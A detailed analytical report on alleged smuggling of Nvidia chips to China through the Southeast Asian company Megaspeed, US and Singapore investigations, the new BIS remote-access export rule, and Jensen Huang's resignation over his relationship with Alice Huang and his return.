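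CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) later made the broader allegation that dozens of Commerce investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Four anonymous sources told CBS that frustrated investigators began sending cases to the FBI instead. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the allegations "completely false", according to International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026).

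The departments had already defended their record in the joint statement, writing that under the Trump administration prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. This is good evidence that enforcement did not stop everywhere, but it does not refute the CBS account. Dozens of other investigations could still have stalled, and the total would include cases that agents sent to the FBI.

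Congressional Democrats are examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials influenced the Megaspeed inquiry, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee expects Lutnick to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily.

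### Trade records and contracts

Reporters have collected a lot of evidence about Megaspeed, but much of it has little to do with smuggling. Some of it concerns hidden Chinese ownership, which could make a sale unlawful even if the GPUs never left Johor. Much of the rest concerns remote rental, which was lawful before November 2026 under BIS's published position.

Customs data cannot distinguish between these possibilities. An import entry shows that a server arrived in Malaysia. A smuggler would be unlikely to file an accurate export entry when it left, so onward shipments to China would be missing from the data or mislabeled.

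Outsiders also cannot reliably estimate how many chips are missing by subtracting the machines in data centres from total imports, because published import totals differ too widely. The New York Times counted nearly $2 billion of Nvidia hardware, while Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion.

The internal records that Reuters obtained are more detailed, but they show no hardware reaching China either. That is only weak evidence in Megaspeed's favour, because the records are contract approvals, and a company that was smuggling servers would probably not mention it there. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had obtained US export licences, according to The Straits Times.

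Megaspeed's Singapore company signed a $42 million supplement for 166 H800 units, or about $253,000 each. The H800, Nvidia's earlier chip for China, is an H100 with slower links to other chips. Megaspeed paid Aivres about $245,000 for each H100 server, so it seems to have paid slightly more for a weaker machine that nobody outside China needed, which an investigator would want to understand. One innocent explanation is that H100s were scarce in 2024 and suppliers had H800s that they could no longer sell in China. The supplement may also have covered more than the servers.

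The records also contain a $44 million agreement between Megaspeed companies for 200 H200 servers. Transfers within a corporate group are ordinary, but each one adds a step to tracing a server from its original invoice to its current location. Other entries, for networking equipment from the Chinese suppliers Ruijie and Accelink, have no bearing on whether Nvidia chips went to China.

Most of the large contracts, including Apex's, are for computing services. They are strong evidence that Alibaba's subsidiary rented capacity on a very large scale. Megaspeed also leased 96 megawatts of data centre space in Malaysia for seven years, which is hard to explain if the servers went to China, although a company could rent out some servers and smuggle others.

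### Counting the servers

Physical inspection is the best test for smuggling. Each data centre GPU has its own serial number, so an inspector can check the chips in the racks against the supplier's invoices. The inspector should switch the machines on and read the numbers electronically, because counting the servers would not reveal dummies. In a separate case in March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that the defendants had set up dummy servers for inspectors after the real ones had gone to China.

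Nvidia said in 2025 that its staff had visited Megaspeed sites and found no evidence of diversion. This is the main evidence against smuggling, and Nvidia's engineers are better placed than almost anyone to recognise their own chips. But Nvidia had sold the hardware through its partners and had an obvious interest in the result. Without the serial numbers, outsiders also cannot tell what share of the machines its staff saw. Nvidia had already stopped supplying Megaspeed by then, though it may have done so just as a precaution, because Commerce had asked for its sales records a month before.

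Electricity provides a much cruder check. If half of the 136,000 chips in Bloomberg's import estimate were Blackwells, running all the chips would take roughly 200 megawatts. This assumes 10 kilowatts for a server with eight older GPUs and 120 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Blackwells. The leases with YTL and DayOne cover 114 megawatts. Megaspeed also had leases with Bridge Data Centres for $122 million and Brightray Science for $53 million, which would add about 26 megawatts if they ran for five years at YTL's price.

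That comes to about 140 megawatts, well short of 200, but the shortfall is not evidence of smuggling. Bloomberg's estimate may be too high, and some servers may have been waiting in warehouses. The calculation also leaves out any sites in Thailand and Indonesia. It omits a $66 million lease with GDS as well, because DayOne used to be GDS's international business and the two entries may refer to the same space. Because of these uncertainties, investigators need a proper count.

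In the press report most relevant to smuggling, Free Malaysia Today wrote in 2026 that a site in China tied to Alice Huang used Nvidia's Blackwell technology. BIS has never eased its policy on sales of Blackwell data centre chips to China, so finding them there would raise the question of how they arrived. The exact model matters because the Blackwell family includes gaming cards that Nvidia has sold lawfully in China. The site also may not be Megaspeed's. To link it to the company, investigators would have to match serial numbers in China with hardware that Megaspeed bought. Megaspeed says that no verifiable evidence supports the allegations against it.

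### Ownership records

Evidence about Megaspeed's ownership helps determine whether suppliers needed a licence to sell to it, but not whether chips were smuggled. International Business Times states that sales to Megaspeed would not have been illegal at the time, but this is true only if the company registers are accurate.

Reporters have found some evidence linking Megaspeed to China, such as its past as 7Road's Singapore arm, but it is weak. None of it shows that a Chinese company is the current parent, and Alice Huang's control, if she had it, would not by itself make the parent Chinese.

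Prosecutors can obtain evidence that reporters cannot. Banks usually clear international dollar payments through the United States, so a US subpoena could reveal who sent Megaspeed money and on whose instructions. Investigators could also look for a private agreement about Swiftdata's shares, or for messages in which somebody in China told Tan Yong Pong what to sign. Except for civil penalties, which do not require knowledge, such evidence could support a case against a supplier only if the supplier knew or had reason to know the facts it showed.

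### Witnesses

BIS agents questioned Alice Huang in June 2025, but no transcript is public. AsiaOne refers to reports that she helped arrange deals to smuggle chips to China. Reuters could not verify those reports or her alleged links to the Chinese government, and China has called the accusations groundless. The reports and the anonymous officials who suspected Megaspeed of smuggling have not given details that an outsider could check, such as a date, a route or a recipient.

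On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman). It was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The admission is credible because it was against his company's interest.

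Senators from both parties also asked Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But his admission was about smuggling in general. International Business Times reports that he thought it possible that chips were being smuggled regardless of Megaspeed, and that he called the supply chain "very complicated". Nvidia sells mostly through other companies, so its chief executive is not a reliable source on where a particular server went.

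### What proof looked like in a Texas case

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Prosecutors said that Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Their evidence covered the goods, the paperwork and the money:

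| | Texas case | Public evidence on Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | H100s and H200s sent, or about to be sent, to China and other restricted destinations | Imports into Southeast Asia |
| Paperwork | False descriptions of the chips and hidden recipients | No false shipping document made public |
| Money | More than $50 million that originated in China | Billions of dollars from an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, under contracts for computing services |
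| Seizures | Over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash seized in the wider operation | None announced |
| Company's position | Guilty plea | Denies wrongdoing |

Payments from a Chinese customer could be for smuggled chips or for rented ones. In the Texas case, the money was incriminating because it was tied to specific boxes with false descriptions. The public evidence on Megaspeed includes plenty of money and hardware, but it doesn't tie the money to falsely described boxes.

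In the Texas case, the chips were leaving the United States, so agents could stop a shipment and open it. Megaspeed's servers were mostly in Malaysia, where US agents would depend on foreign police, suppliers' records or informants. The lack of a seizure is therefore weaker evidence of innocence than it would be for a company in the United States.

### Singapore's investigation

Singapore's home affairs ministry said on 12 November 2026 that the country's police and customs service had opened their own investigations into Megaspeed, other companies and the people who ran them. The investigations apparently started in February 2025, four months before the visit with US agents. *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026) reports that the investigation was still open when Prime Minister Lawrence Wong spoke about it in Canberra on 24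 November, hours after the US listing.

The prime minister said that Singapore was examining whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore law. He said, "We do not enforce America's export controls", but added that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around them. A shipment that violates the EAR is therefore not automatically a crime in Singapore, but lying to a supplier about who will use a server can be. In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about the final users. A similar case against Megaspeed would require evidence of a false statement, but prosecutors might not have to prove that the chips reached China.

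Singapore is still trying to identify the end users and verify the documents behind Megaspeed's purchases. The prime minister said his government did not have full information on where the chips ended up. Asked whether Washington had helped enough, he replied, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming."

According to Public Trust Tracker, Singapore asked for US help in September 2025 and said that it received "limited information or assistance". The request came a month after Teter's email and shortly before Commerce reportedly stopped work, so confusion over who was in charge in Washington may partly explain the limited help. US prosecutors also often withhold evidence from foreign governments to protect a criminal case. The two governments are now discussing how to share information so that the United States can carry out its own enforcement.

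AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) says US authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. That goes further than the public documents. BIS cited a risk of diversion when it listed the company, and the two departments referred in their joint statement to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

Singapore police detained Alice Huang during their investigation but released her because, the prime minister said, there was no basis for further prosecution. In the United States, no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported as of 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Public Trust Tracker still listed no public charges or court filings on 1 December. US prosecutors can keep an indictment sealed until they make an arrest, so undisclosed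 charges could exist.

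## Chips already installed and computing rented from abroad

If Bloomberg's import estimate is right and the servers are still where Megaspeed put them, the company has about 136,000 Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The listing restricts what suppliers can send to Megaspeed. It has far less effect on machines already installed, and almost none on the customers who use them over the internet. The November interim rule limits those customers more, through a separate control on data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

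### Servers that the listed companies already own

The Entity List requires licences for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The companies can keep and run the servers they own because doing so involves none of these. Megaspeed can therefore run its GPUs indefinitely without asking BIS, as long as it can power, cool and repair them.

This could change if investigators found that the original sales were illegal. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR bars anyone from using, storing, servicing, financing or reselling an item if they know that someone broke the regulations in connection with it. If investigators established, for example, that Speedmatrix had a Chinese ultimate parent when it bought H100s without a licence in 2024, anyone who knew this could break the law by operating or hosting those chips, even if the chips had never left Johor. This risk comes from the original sale and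 would exist without the listing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the May document on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, did not require "bona fide" data centre operators to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing advanced chips. This relief was to last "until further notice". The law firm Hogan Lovells reads it as covering data centres that may have received chips without a necessary licence. Megaspeed could cite the passage, but it may struggle to convince officials that it is a bona fide operator because the bureau has since named it as a diversion risk.

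**Repair** needs no licence if nobody supplies Megaspeed with an item subject to the EAR. For example, its technicians can fit a spare part it already has. But Nvidia would need a licence to email them an unpublished repair procedure, because that would be an export of technology. Megaspeed can probably send a broken GPU to a repair centre in Taiwan without a licence under the listing, because Megaspeed is not the recipient. The repair centre would need a licence to send the GPU back.

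**Spare parts** are a bigger problem. A US-made part needs a licence even if a distributor in Kuala Lumpur already has it in stock, because selling it to Speedmatrix would be an in-country transfer. Parts made elsewhere, such as fans or power supplies, are often outside the EAR. GPUs fail often enough for spare parts to matter. Meta reported in 2024 that GPU faults had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model more than 200 times in 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. Megaspeed can strip some servers for parts to keep others running, so its clusters would probably shrink slowly instead of stopping.

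**Software updates** can also need a licence. BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, as Wiley explain in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Nvidia would therefore need a licence to send Megaspeed an update that it supplies only to customers. Open-source software such as Linux is generally outside the EAR because anyone can get it. Nvidia's free public drivers are harder to classify because their status may depend on what Nvidia's terms let users do with them. Renewing a subscription with a new software key, the code that unlocks a program, would probably need a licence too. BIS clarified its controls on these keys in a December 2024 rule, which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarise. Without updates, the GPUs would keep working on old software, but unpatched security flaws would build up each month.

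**Resale** is mostly outside the listing, because the licence requirement applies when a listed company is the buyer, a consignee or the end user, and Megaspeed would be the seller. But an advanced chip sold within Malaysia still needs a licence under the five-country rule unless the buyer qualifies for the exemption for US companies, so an American cloud company with a Malaysian data centre may be the easiest customer to find. A sale to China needs a licence whoever the seller is. Buyers would also worry about General Prohibition Ten and would probably demand a large discount or proof that the original purchase was lawful.

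**Relocation** within Malaysia does not require a licence if the servers' user and use stay the same, so Speedmatrix could move them to another building if a landlord evicted it. Moving them to Thailand would be a reexport to a listed company, which would require a licence for every item subject to the EAR in the shipment, including the cables. BIS would almost certainly refuse. If Speedmatrix couldn't find another building in Malaysia, it would therefore have to sell the servers or store them.

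### Why Megaspeed can still rent to Chinese customers

The listing does not by itself ban Megaspeed from renting computing power to anyone. When an engineer in Hangzhou logs in to a server in Johor, the server does not move and Megaspeed receives nothing from a US supplier. BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014 treated computing provided this way as outside the EAR, and BIS did not withdraw them when it listed the seven companies.

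Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that many people see this as a gap in BIS's legal powers as well as in its rules. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. BIS issued the November interim rule without that power, which probably explains the rule's roundabout design. The new licence requirement formally applies to *chips* going to certain data centres, or to a change in how a data centre uses them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of research by the firm of that name, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is a useful shorthand. Wiley conclude that BIS has narrowed its old position considerably without abandoning it.

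### The remote-access control

Under section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence to send advanced chips, or computers that contain them, to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies from China or certain other countries.

#### Knowledge

This rule depends on what the supplier knew at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, knowing a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if the supplier deliberately avoided finding out. A supplier that asked sensible questions and was told a convincing lie has probably not broken this rule. The Entity List requirement is stricter, because a supplier can be fined for shipping to a listed company even if it acted in good faith.

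The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later starts renting a large share to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster point out that this requirement covers even those who took no part in the original sale, such as a company that bought the servers second-hand.

#### A significant volume

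BIS set the limit at 12,000,000 of aggregate total processing performance. An H100 scores 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A Chinese customer can use up to 757 H100s, enough to fill 94 ordinary eight-GPU servers, without exceeding the limit. With Nvidia's GB200 Blackwell chips, which score about 40,000 each, the customer can use four racks of 72 but not five. The 44,820 petaflops in Apex's agreement with Megaspeed would score about 717 million, or 60 times the limit, if that figure refers to 16-bit operations.

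The limit applies to computing capacity, regardless of how long a company rents it. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit, but one that rents 700 for three years does not. Companies can still do serious work within it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million GPU hours on H800s. On 757 H100s, that many hours would take about five months. Leading models now need far more computing, so the limit is much more restrictive for a company trying to match them.

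BIS counts the computing in "linked data centers" together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing among them. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

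Another reason to separate them is that the control depends on what the data centre does, not on who will use the chips in a particular shipment. If a supplier knows that a data centre already rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, it may need a licence to send that data centre servers, even if they are all for a customer in Germany.

#### The customer's ultimate parent

As in the 2023 requirement for chip sales, the test is whether the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, which under US export rules includes Hong Kong. The requirement therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, but not a company with Chinese founders that is really headquartered in Singapore and has no Chinese parent.

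Access can be direct or indirect. If an unrelated Singapore reseller rents the cluster and passes the computing on to a company in Shenzhen, the data centre is still serving the Shenzhen company.

#### Review and exemptions

BIS reviews applications case by case, so it has not ruled out large rentals to Chinese companies. It may set conditions similar to those for selling H200s to China. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that buyers under that policy have to screen their own customers to keep companies on US prohibited lists, or with ties to foreign militaries, from using the chips remotely.

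The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos appear in a social media feed. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security as the advanced models the rule is meant to restrict. Chinese shopping and video companies run such systems on a huge scale, so the exemption could be worth a lot to them. It is also hard to police, because a customer can train a recommender and then use the same GPUs to train a language model.

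#### The 90 days

Data centres that were already providing more than the limit before 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Under the rule, those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS would normally warn of fines or prosecution, and the different wording may reflect doubt about whether it can punish a company for continuing a service that was lawful when it began. The threat is still serious for an operator that needs to buy each new generation of chips.

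### A cluster in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent owns 125 servers with 1,000 H100s in Johor. It rents all the servers to an AI developer in Shenzhen, which uses them to train a language model. The cluster has a total processing performance of 15.8 million.

| | Before 19 November 2026 | From 19 November | If the operator is on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying more H100 servers for the developer | No licence | Licence under the country rule and the remote-access control, with case-by-case review | Licence under the listing too, almost certainly refused |
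| Starting the rental on servers it already owns | No licence | Licence under the remote-access control | Licence, probably refused |
| Continuing a rental that started earlier | No licence | Licence by 17 February 2027 | Licence by 17 February 2027, probably refused |

Before 19 November, the whole arrangement was lawful under BIS's published position. An unlisted operator now has three options. It can apply for a licence, cut the developer back to 94 servers and find another customer for the remaining 31, or ask the developer to use the cluster only for a recommender system. If it chooses the second option and has other Chinese customers, it should count their computing as well. The third option doesn't help a developer that wants to train a language model.

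If the operator is on the Entity List, the listing still does not require it to stop serving the developer. But the operator would probably not get the licence that the remote-access control requires, because it would be the end user of the chips and its application would also face the listing's presumption of denial. It could keep serving the developer below the limit.

Megaspeed might also ignore the deadline, because the threat of future export restrictions means little to a company that already cannot buy anything subject to the EAR. BIS would then have to argue that continuing the rental was itself a violation, or pressure the landlord, the supplier of spare parts and the Malaysian government. The control may therefore be weakest against companies whose supply BIS has already cut off.

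### How BIS could find out who is using a chip

End-use checks and software that reports a chip's location help establish where a chip is, but not who is using it. The operator has much better evidence, because it has to know how many GPUs each customer has reserved to bill them correctly, and it can usually see where logins come from. BIS can ask for these records when it reviews a licence application, and US investigators can subpoena banks about dollar payments. Staff, competitors and former customers may also come forward. Chinese developers sometimes publish the number and type of GPUs they used for a model, which at least gives officials a starting point.

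Intermediary companies are a bigger problem. A Chinese developer could rent computing through a Singapore reseller that pays from a Singapore bank and connects through a Singapore network, and the operator might then see no sign of a Chinese user.

BIS expects operators and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. This is broader than the licence test, which depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. An operator that found a Chinese investor owned 30 percent of a customer would not automatically need a licence, but would have good reason to ask who ran the company.

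Such enquiries can create legal problems. The law firm Parker Poe (2026), discussing the suspended Affiliates Rule, warned that the EU's data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may bar companies from obtaining the ownership data that BIS wants. Operators could face the same conflict here, although finding one ultimate parent is easier than adding up the shares of every listed owner.

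BIS also has limited power over a Malaysian company with no assets in the United States. In the interim rule, BIS warned governments that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Possible consequences for those countries include import restrictions, tougher licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. BIS could also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. A country that depends on exports to the United States may find the threat of import restrictions more persuasive than any fine on one of its data centres.

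Lawyers say the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres are important points to raise before comments close on 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster also advise companies to consider challenging the claims in the rule about past projects. If BIS maintains that some earlier rentals were unlawful, an operator that applies for a licence to continue one may give officials evidence against itself. That could discourage applications from the companies BIS most wants to hear from.

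### Effects so far

Nvidia had begun to pressure its customers before the rule came out. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in early November that the company had told cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. BIS adopted a very different test, based on a computing limit. A large provider could earn 80 percent of its revenue outside China and still exceed that limit many times over, while a small one could serve only Chinese customers and stay below it.

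Nvidia has reportedly blocked AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia since the rule took effect, while it and its partners work out how to comply. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times's sources. If the report is right, operators with no Chinese customers are also waiting for servers.

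SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in the 16 days to 5 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of the delayed business may go ahead once operators get licences or Nvidia resumes shipments. The Megaspeed listing affects only seven companies, so the total shouldn't be attributed to it.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. The day before the rule took effect, its government said that data centres there must comply with the US requirements, as reported in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Analysts warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth.

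SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese AI companies may respond by training their models in China and running them abroad. The control covers both activities, but running a model is much easier than training one to divide among small, unconnected data centres that each stay below the limit. Training in China requires enough good chips there. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China, a figure for the whole market and not for Megaspeed. If that is roughly right, the largest Chinese developers could move some of their training to China fairly quickly, while smaller ones that relied on rented clusters would have more trouble.

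## Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, his resignation and his return

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect that she worked with Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Nvidia's board brought him back 11 days later, after President Trump pressed for his return. By early December no prosecutor had announced charges against either of them.

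### From the first report to the resignation

The New York Times broke the story on 29 October, according to *"Diva Down:" Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (Tangermann, 2026). The newspaper reported that the United States had identified Alice Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset, and that electronic surveillance aimed at her had picked up Jensen Huang. He acknowledged the affair only after that report. He had previously described the relationship as normal interactions with a business customer, according to *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (The Straits Times, 2026), a syndicated New York Times article.

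He had also denied to Nvidia's board that the relationship was improper, according to a Wired report cited in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026). He later apologised to employees in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, writing, "I was unfaithful to my wife."

For Nvidia's governance, the denial probably matters more than the affair. US officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and directors could not decide whether their chief executive should stay out of decisions about the company unless he told them the truth about his ties to it.

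On 8 November Nvidia said that a board committee would investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang. Two days later, according to Nvidia, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

That week the Times reported that Huang had also had an affair with a subordinate at Nvidia. Newsroom America cites a Reuters report that he had intimate relationships with two employees. This is a separate governance problem, since a chief executive has power over employees' pay and careers.

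Nvidia announced the resignation on 12 November without giving a reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and the directors began looking for a permanent one. Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair.

### The espionage allegation

Anonymous sources who described US intelligence reports to The New York Times said that Alice Huang was in touch with an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. They also said that US agencies had evidence that her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with the ministry. According to The Straits Times, the intelligence includes shipping records that show the pair's role in a network of Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed.

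None of these reports is public, so outsiders cannot tell what the contacts were about. Contact with an intelligence officer is weaker evidence than taking instructions from one. A Chinese businesswoman who bought restricted chips might well attract the ministry's attention whether or not she wanted it. The October report that the United States had identified her as an asset makes a stronger claim, but it also relies on unpublished intelligence.

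Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion about whether she was a spy, though "of course DOJ is investigating or looking at it" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO just days after rejecting his offer to return*). This does not contradict the intelligence reports, since intelligence agencies can act on probabilities without the evidence prosecutors need in court.

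China has denied that she is a spy. Singapore's authorities said they had not investigated her for espionage, according to AsiaOne, so their decision to release her has no bearing on the allegation. Neither she nor Kang responded to the Times's requests for comment on 22 November. Bloomberg has reported that she is now in China with Beijing's knowledge, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, so US investigators will find it hard to question her again. Her presence there is weak evidence of spying, because a Chinese citizen caught up in a US criminal inquiry would have good reason to stay in China whether or not she was a spy.

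In *Alice Huang*, the businessman Desmond Shum (2026) suspects that she was mainly a commercial fixer and may have been a "white glove", the Chinese term for someone who fronts deals for hidden interests. He bases this on his decades of business in China and on Chinese investigations of her earlier deals, which repeatedly used middlemen and layers of ownership. Shum wrote this 12 days before the Times reported the dates of her contacts with the ministry, and a fixer could also have worked with spies.

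His theory could be worse for Megaspeed's suppliers than the spying allegation, because a hidden Chinese owner would mean they had needed licences to sell it advanced chips.

The Justice Department has also been looking into the relationship, according to the same ChinaTechNews.com article. To bring an export case, prosecutors would need evidence of more than an affair, such as knowing help with an unlicensed sale or the disclosure of controlled technology, which can count as an export even in conversation. Trump said Blanche had confirmed that the government has no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang.

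### How the dates compare with the chip sales

The Times gives more precise dates for the contacts with Chinese intelligence than for the affair. It first describes more than a year of contacts during the affair, but later says only that the two periods at least partly overlapped.

| Date | Nvidia and Megaspeed | Alice Huang |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Nvidia makes Megaspeed an official cloud partner | Her firm sells its shares in Megaspeed |
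| June 2024 | Megaspeed starts importing Nvidia chips | |
| Spring 2025 | Imports continue, and in May Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records | Reported contacts with the ministry begin |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list | US and Singapore officials interview her as chief executive |
| Late July 2025 | Shipments of advanced chips have stopped | |
| 30 August 2025 | | She leaves Megaspeed, according to the company |
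| Autumn 2026 | | Reported contacts end |

Megaspeed had been importing Nvidia chips for about nine months before the first reported contact. The contacts overlapped with the imports for at most five months, then continued for more than a year. The ministry therefore probably did not use these contacts to set up the original business, though US agencies may have missed earlier ones.

It is less clear when the relationship began. If it began before November 2023, investigators would want to know whether it helped Megaspeed become a cloud partner. If it began in 2024, they would want to know whether it helped Megaspeed get scarce chips. If it began after July 2025, it could not have affected the shipments but could still have affected how Nvidia dealt with the US inquiry.

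Whichever is right, Jensen Huang had a conflict of interest. For at least part of the government's investigation of Megaspeed, Nvidia's chief executive was in, or had been in, an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who had been running the company.

The overlap does not show that he did anything for Megaspeed. Most of its servers came from Aivres, not directly from Nvidia. Nvidia also cut Megaspeed off in June 2025, but this is only weak evidence against favouritism because Commerce was already asking questions. Internal messages about Megaspeed's partner status, its place in the queue for chips and the no-sell decision would be much better evidence. Kim's team should be able to get them.

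US officials never gave Jensen Huang a "defensive briefing", a warning that someone close to him had been linked to a foreign intelligence service, according to The Straits Times. He might have ended the relationship or told the board if they had, but a warning could also have exposed the surveillance.

### Trump's part in the return

The board at first refused to take Huang back. In the week after his resignation, he wrote online that he would be "honored" to return if asked. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jones told investors on 17 November that the board did not intend to reinstate him.

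Trump had already been calling for his return in public. Over the weekend of 21 and 22 November, administration officials worked on a plan and offered Nvidia assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. Newsroom America, citing The New York Times, reports that Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board. Vance sought two assurances that the directors needed:

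- The administration did not believe that Huang was a threat to national security.
- Huang was not facing criminal charges.

Trump spoke to Huang on Sunday. He also posted that reinstatement would be "the best thing for the company" (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The board announced its decision the next morning.

Trump took credit at once, telling CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to Huamani and Madhani. He would not say whether he had called in to the board meeting, but said that he was "basically" represented there. Nvidia said only that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government". Newsroom America writes that the board's statement said Trump had pressed for the decision, but the statement does not mention him.

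The assurances are narrower than they may sound. Huang was not facing charges in November, but he could still be charged later, and the Justice Department was still running a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. The national security assurance covered only Huang, not his former customer, so it is compatible with the listing of Megaspeed hours later. But if prosecutors found evidence against him, they would now have to contradict something the president has announced in the attorney general's name.

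It is also unclear how much weight Trump gave the intelligence. US officials told the Times that, before the scandal became public, advisers had informed him at least twice of Alice Huang's links to the spy agency and her closeness to Jensen Huang. They said he played down the concerns and did not want to intervene, because he saw Jensen Huang as an ally and Nvidia as essential to the economy and the stock market. If the officials are right, Trump had decided that Jensen Huang was valuable long before anyone asked him to vouch for the Nvidia chief. *U.S. Tracked Alice Huang's Contacts With China Spy Agency During Nvidia Affair* (Swan, Barnes and Haberman, 2026) reports that Trump has said nobody in his government told him of any such intelligence. "I don't know that she is a spy", he said.

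### What the board required

The board did not announce any restrictions on Huang. It said that he supported its investigation and would cooperate with it, and that the investigation would continue to its conclusion. Its other safeguards apply to Nvidia as a whole:

- **A national security and export control committee.** Nvidia announced this on 17 November, when the board still had no plans to bring Huang back. The members are three independent directors: Suzanne Nora Johnson, who chairs it, Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. They will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts.
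- **A chief compliance officer.** This is a new position, and the officer will report to the board's governance committee. Nvidia has only begun its search.
- **A separate chair.** Jones keeps the post, which did not exist before Huang resigned.

The most useful change is probably that Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the new committee, so they can raise a concern about a customer without going through the chief executive. But Nvidia's original plan also had them report to Kress, then interim chief executive, on day-to-day operations. If Huang took over that oversight when he returned as chief executive, the teams that check sales for export risks now report partly to him.

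A rule barring Huang from decisions about Megaspeed, its affiliates and the federal inquiry would be a more direct safeguard. The board may have privately agreed to such a rule. Nolan lists the controls on Huang among the open questions about his return.

### Arguments over the decision

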